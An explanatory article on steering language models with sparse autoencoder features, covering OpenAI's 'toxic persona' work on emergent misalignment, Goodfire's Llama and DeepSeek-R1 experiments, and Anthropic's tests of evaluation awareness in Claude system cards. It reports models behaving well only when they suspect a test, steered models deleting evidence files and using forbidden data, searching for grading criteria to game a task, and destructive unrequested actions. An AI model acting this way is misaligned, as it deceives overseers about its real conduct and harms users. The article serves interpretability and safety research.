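The team labelled the features last, which avoided the problem of features that have a correct label but no useful effect. The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth in step 2. It is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the team labelled it "toxic persona". Six of the other nine relate to sarcasm, at least loosely, and the rest to fiction or first-person narrative.

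### Turning the persona up and down

The team used additive steering at every token. Turning up the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The paper plots these results against steering strength, measured relative to the typical length of the activation vectors.

Turning the feature down is more informative than turning it up, because a strong push towards toxic speech might make any model sound malicious, regardless of its fine-tuning. If subtracting the same direction makes a corrupted model behave well again, the model was probably relying on that direction. This is not quite proof, because subtracting a fixed amount can also push a model past neutral into unusually mild text. The effects of turning features up are probably somewhat exaggerated, since the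 team chose the ten features for their effects on the same 44 prompts.

On a broader set of prompts, the features produced different kinds of misbehaviour, which is some evidence that their effects are specific. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas the "sarcasm/satire" feature did cause factual errors. However, no single feature produced exactly the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models, so several features were probably involved. The decoder directions of the most important features also overlap more than those of random features, so steering with one partly steers with the others.

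Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on GPT-4o, but they can apply the method to other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did so with four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning on misaligned data again strengthened features for sarcasm and deception, along with some for jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. In the strongest case, steering with a single feature made 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. Single-feature steering also brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misalignment. These results show that the GPT-4o finding isn't peculiar to one company's model or SAE.

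Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for texts linked to the features that had worked, to learn where such features come from. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This fits the explanation Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had proposed, that a model learns many characters from ordinary text and fine-tuning on bad advice brings out the characters who would give such advice.

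### Retraining instead of steering

The OpenAI team found that a little more fine-tuning was enough to correct the misalignment, and it didn't propose steering as the remedy. After 35 training steps on secure code, the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code fell to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice, a different field, lowered it to 0.5%.

A developer who can retrain the model therefore has little reason to keep subtracting a direction at every token, especially at strengths that allow up to 10% of answers to be incoherent. That much incoherence is reasonable in an experiment about causes but would be a serious defect in a product.

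The team saw more practical value in measuring the feature's activity than in steering with it. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona was already noticeably more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. With more bad examples, the score rose too. A developer could therefore use the feature as an early warning. But the team chose the feature already knowing which misbehaviour to look for, and it acknowledges that finding an unknown problem would be harder. It had partial success when it ranked features by their activity on the fine-tuning data alone, without the test prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100.

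According to the paper, SAEs also let the team make progress faster than they could with simpler methods of finding directions. This claim is about how quickly researchers can form a good hypothesis, and it doesn't show whether a dense steering vector would have changed the model's behaviour more cleanly than an SAE feature did.

### Pirate speech in Llama-3.3-70B

Goodfire built its SAE for Llama-3.3-70B as a tool for controlling the model. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) introduced it as part of a service that let programmers steer the model. Goodfire trained the SAE at layer 50 on chat conversations, and its model page lists an L0 of 121. McKenzie and colleagues later used the same SAE to study resistance to steering.

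In the main demonstration, the model described the Andromeda Galaxy while a feature for pirate speech was turned up. Claude rated each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how much it sounded like a pirate. Steering strengths are in Goodfire's own units.

| Strength | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech | – |
| 0.6 | Full pirate speech | Mostly correct, except for the galaxy's size |
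| 1.0 | Full pirate speech | Many wrong, with distances and speeds in nautical units |
| 1.4 | Still rated highly | All wrong |

The style changed abruptly at a strength of about 0.5, while accuracy declined gradually, so there was a usable range in which the model talked like a pirate and got most of the astronomy right. The judge's score didn't show where that range ended, because the judge had no instruction to check facts. AxBench's ratings could miss errors in the same way, since a fluent, relevant answer can still be false.

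Goodfire doesn't know how steering damages the recall of facts. The nautical units suggest that the feature represents more than a style of speech. A pirate feature could plausibly also introduce ships and knots, and the model might then change its numbers to match. This could explain some of the errors at moderate strengths, but probably not a complete loss of accuracy.

Goodfire also reports that, in its experience, SAEs that are narrower and sparser than usual steer better, while wider ones are probably better for classifying text. This fits the concern that feature splitting weakens individual features, but Goodfire gives no measurements, and it changed width and sparsity together.

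Before offering its SAEs to users, the company removed features that it considered harmful, most of them related to graphic descriptions of crime. It also removed dead features. Together, these removals came to about 3.5% of the features for the 70-billion-parameter model and about 30% for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the figures combine both kinds of removal, the difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of scale. If a user searched this service for a crime-related feature and found none, the SAE might still have learned one that the company removed.

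### Where steering takes hold in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two SAEs for R1, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. Goodfire used them to steer R1 successfully, but ran into two complications it had not seen in other models.

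Goodfire normally starts steering at the first token of a response, but this failed on R1. Steering worked only once the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's chains of thought in English begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model has come to treat this opening as part of the prompt. In support of this, the mix of active features changes sharply after the opening, and the last few tokens of the opening have far stronger activations than normal, which Goodfire usually sees at the very start of a response.

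The post doesn't specify whether the failed attempts kept adding the direction after the opening. If they did, as seems likely, then steering the opening must have disrupted the steering that followed. In that case, a benchmark that steers from the first token would give low scores to features that work well when steering starts a few words later.

R1 also responded unusually to steering strength. In most models, steering harder strengthens the intended effect until the text becomes incoherent. On R1, some features stopped working before that point, and the model returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent at still higher strengths. In one example, Goodfire asked R1 for 1024 times 2 while turning up a feature for division, to make it divide instead. In another, it asked for the meaning of life while turning up a feature for answering quickly, which shortened the model's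 thinking. The demonstrations mark strengths of 5 to 7 as successful in both cases, on a scale that goes up to 10.

Goodfire tentatively suggests that R1 recognises its own confusion and corrects course. Reasoning models often abandon an approach that isn't working, and training might have taught R1 to do the same when its activations are badly disturbed. Llama-3.3-70B also sometimes recovered under steering, but at moderate rather than high strengths. Since R1 differs from Goodfire's earlier models in its training as well as its size, the behaviour can't be attributed to size.

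Goodfire presents both findings as early observations. It gives examples but had not investigated how common either effect was. The findings are still useful for testing features on a reasoning model, because a feature that does nothing at high strength may work at a lower strength or when steering starts at a later token.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how the model was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used steering to investigate a weakness in these tests. The model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it recognised the test, the good results would be misleading.

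Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model from partway through training, then looked for features that had become more active by the end of training. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, some of the largest increases were in features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. OpenAI made much the same kind of comparison with GPT-4o.

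The team steered against these four features and six others, whose labels include "Living in a simulation or dream". It also steered against four dense steering vectors, each derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". It applied all steering at every token position. The table shows three of the tests. The team did not steer Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model.

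| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the invented prompts that tempted the model to misbehave, steering with any of the 14 vectors made it mention tests significantly less often. The effect on its behavior was less consistent, and most of the vectors led to misaligned actions on 0 to 5% of the prompts.

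In one scenario, the model worked for a company that had been sharing confidential techniques with students, and could delete the evidence unobserved. Without steering, it refused. When Anthropic steered against a dense vector representing being tested, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic points out that the steering might simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

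### Random directions as a control

To check whether any strong disturbance would cause misconduct, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE features on the same 100 prompts tempting the model to misbehave. The random features reduced mentions of a test by less and led to no misaligned actions. If each feature ran on every prompt, that is none in about 1,000 answers, so a rate of eight or nine in 100 is very unlikely to result from general damage to the model.

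This random-direction control is better than anything published for Claude 3 Sonnet, but it works less well for the dense vectors than for the SAE directions. Anthropic gave all the SAE directions the same length, a constant multiple of the residual stream's average length. It scaled the dense vectors by a common factor, so their lengths varied, and a random direction of one fixed length can't match them all. For the same reason, the experiment isn't a fair comparison of features and dense vectors.

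The comparison with random features also can't show that the effect came from awareness of being tested. The feature for fake or suspicious content makes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. Steering against it might make a model less alert to fraud in general, and so more willing to take part in it, whether or not the model believes the scenario is real. Anthropic considers the possibility that its vectors mix awareness of tests with ethical concepts, but thinks this less likely because the texts that activate the features don't suggest that they encode ethics. This particular feature seems to warrant more doubt because it makes the word "fraud" more likely.

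That feature had one of the broadest effects in a further experiment, in which another AI system tried to provoke misconduct in longer conversations with the model. Anthropic had to steer less strongly there to keep the text coherent. In one conversation, the model had to train a content filter and found user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature turned down, it used the data and openly stated that this broke the policy. The strongest effects in the experiment were again significantly larger than those of random features, and mostly consisted of the model going along with harmful instructions.

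Anthropic also examined whether the features matter without steering. In 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model, four of the features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. They may therefore play some part in ordinary behaviour, though evidently a small one.

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 is fairly well aligned even without its awareness of tests, since it never behaved worse under this steering than Sonnet 4 did without steering. The comparison is encouraging but not conclusive, because Anthropic tuned the steering strengths by hand, and steering reduced mentions of tests but did not necessarily remove the model's suspicion that it was being tested. How Sonnet 4.5 would act if fully convinced that a scenario was real remains unknown.

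### Rule-breaking in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic repeated this kind of test on later models. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that steering against evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions and had limited effects elsewhere. According to Anthropic, this could mean that the model behaves somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, reasoning about whether it is being tested might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also reason this way in real use.

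The card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) gives more detail about what SAEs and dense vectors were each used for. Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model and used it mainly to read activations. During training, the company regularly searched transcripts for unusually high activity in features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (cheating to get a good score). For example, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria, which it eventually found.

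For steering, Anthropic collected real sessions in which an earlier version had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked it to delete. It cut each transcript off just before the destructive step and let the model continue under steering. The candidates included SAE features, vectors for emotions and vectors for personality traits. The emotion and personality vectors are dense, and come from contrasts between stories or between models prompted to act in different ways. The three groups that reliably changed the model's conduct all consisted of dense vectors:

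| Vectors turned up | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as peaceful and relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personalities, such as perfectionist and cautious | More | Fewer |

Anthropic measured each effect as the difference between steering towards a vector and steering against it, so damage that is the same in both directions cancels out.

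SAE features for transgressive actions had less predictable effects. In some contexts, turning one up made the action more likely. In others, it seemed to make the model more aware that it was about to break a rule, which led to caution or refusal. This could happen even if the labels were entirely accurate, because a concept such as rule-breaking is relevant both to breaking a rule and to deciding not to. Similarly, the gender bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet represented the subject of gender bias rather than a position on it.

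Anthropic was evidently still using SAEs in 2026, since its card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came after Mythos Preview, again includes SAE analyses of misbehaviour. In its June summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5, the company said "interpretability analyses" had shown that the model knows when its reckless actions are transgressive. That phrase could refer to an SAE, dense vectors or another tool from the Mythos Preview card, the activation verbalizer, which is a model trained to describe activations in words.

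### Steering as a product

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic experiments above changed a model that the public was using. Golden Gate Claude is still the best-known example of steering a public model. Goodfire went further with Ember, a commercial service that included its SAE for Llama-3.3-70B. At launch, Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs among Ember's existing users. The announcement doesn't show how many of them steered a model in regular use, rather than experimenting with one or using the features to classify text.

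By February 2026, Goodfire had withdrawn both the interface and its demonstration. Companies drop services for many reasons, so this isn't evidence that the method failed. Still, it is telling that Goodfire's October 2025 post about production work with Rakuten described using SAE features to detect personal information rather than for steering.

Researchers can still use the SAEs themselves. Goodfire released SAEs for Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*), and Neuronpedia added steering with the 70B model's SAE to its service (*Fall Update*). Goodfire has since moved to bigger models. The description of *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, mentions steering a trillion-parameter model in real time by targeting its internal features.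 It is unclear from the description whether those features came from an SAE, and a live demonstration has the same limits as the Golden Gate Bridge example.

A feature must meet different standards for testing a hypothesis and for controlling a product. To test a hypothesis, researchers need an effect clearly larger than that of a random direction. They can discard garbled answers, as Anthropic did, and choose the strength after seeing what works. A feature that controls a product has to work on requests nobody has tried, at a strength fixed in advance, without making the model worse at anything else. The successes with GPT-4o and Claude meet or nearly meet the standard for hypothesis testing, but they are weak evidence that features can control a product.

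### What outsiders cannot check

| Model | Parameters | SAE | How researchers chose the features | Model weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Middle layer, 2.1 million features | Screened 1,000 candidates by their effect | No |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | Layer 50, L0 of 121 | Picked favourites to demonstrate | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | Layer 37 | Picked examples | Yes |
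| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed | Middle layer | Change during training, and ad hoc searches | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Undisclosed | Two thirds of the way through | Labels that seemed relevant | No |

Anyone with enough computing power can fill most of the gaps in the published descriptions for the two open models. The SAEs are available, so a researcher can count their features, steer with a hundred chosen at random and report how many work. R1 is so large that few people can run it. Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* therefore includes databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature. Outsiders can use these to check the labels, but not the effects of steering.

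With GPT-4o and Claude, outsiders depend on what the companies choose to report. For example, they can only infer the width of Sonnet 4.5's dictionary from the feature numbers in its system card, the highest of which is 1,016,802. If Anthropic numbers its features consecutively, the dictionary has at least about a million, but it could have many more. Outsiders also can't tell whether a wider or narrower dictionary would have given a cleaner feature for the concept of being tested.

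To its credit, OpenAI published how many features it screened. But ten out of 1,000 isn't a success rate, because a feature outside the top ten may have had a weaker effect, and because the candidates were already the ones that fine-tuning had strengthened most. The screening also measured misalignment, not whether each feature did what its label would suggest. Anthropic reported results for all 14 of its vectors on Sonnet 4.5, including those that caused no misconduct. However, it found six of the features by what it calls ad hoc methods and also set the steering strengths ad hoc, and the system card doesn't record how many other features and strengths the team tried. Anthropic acknowledges that more systematic methods for setting the strength would increase confidence in such experiments.
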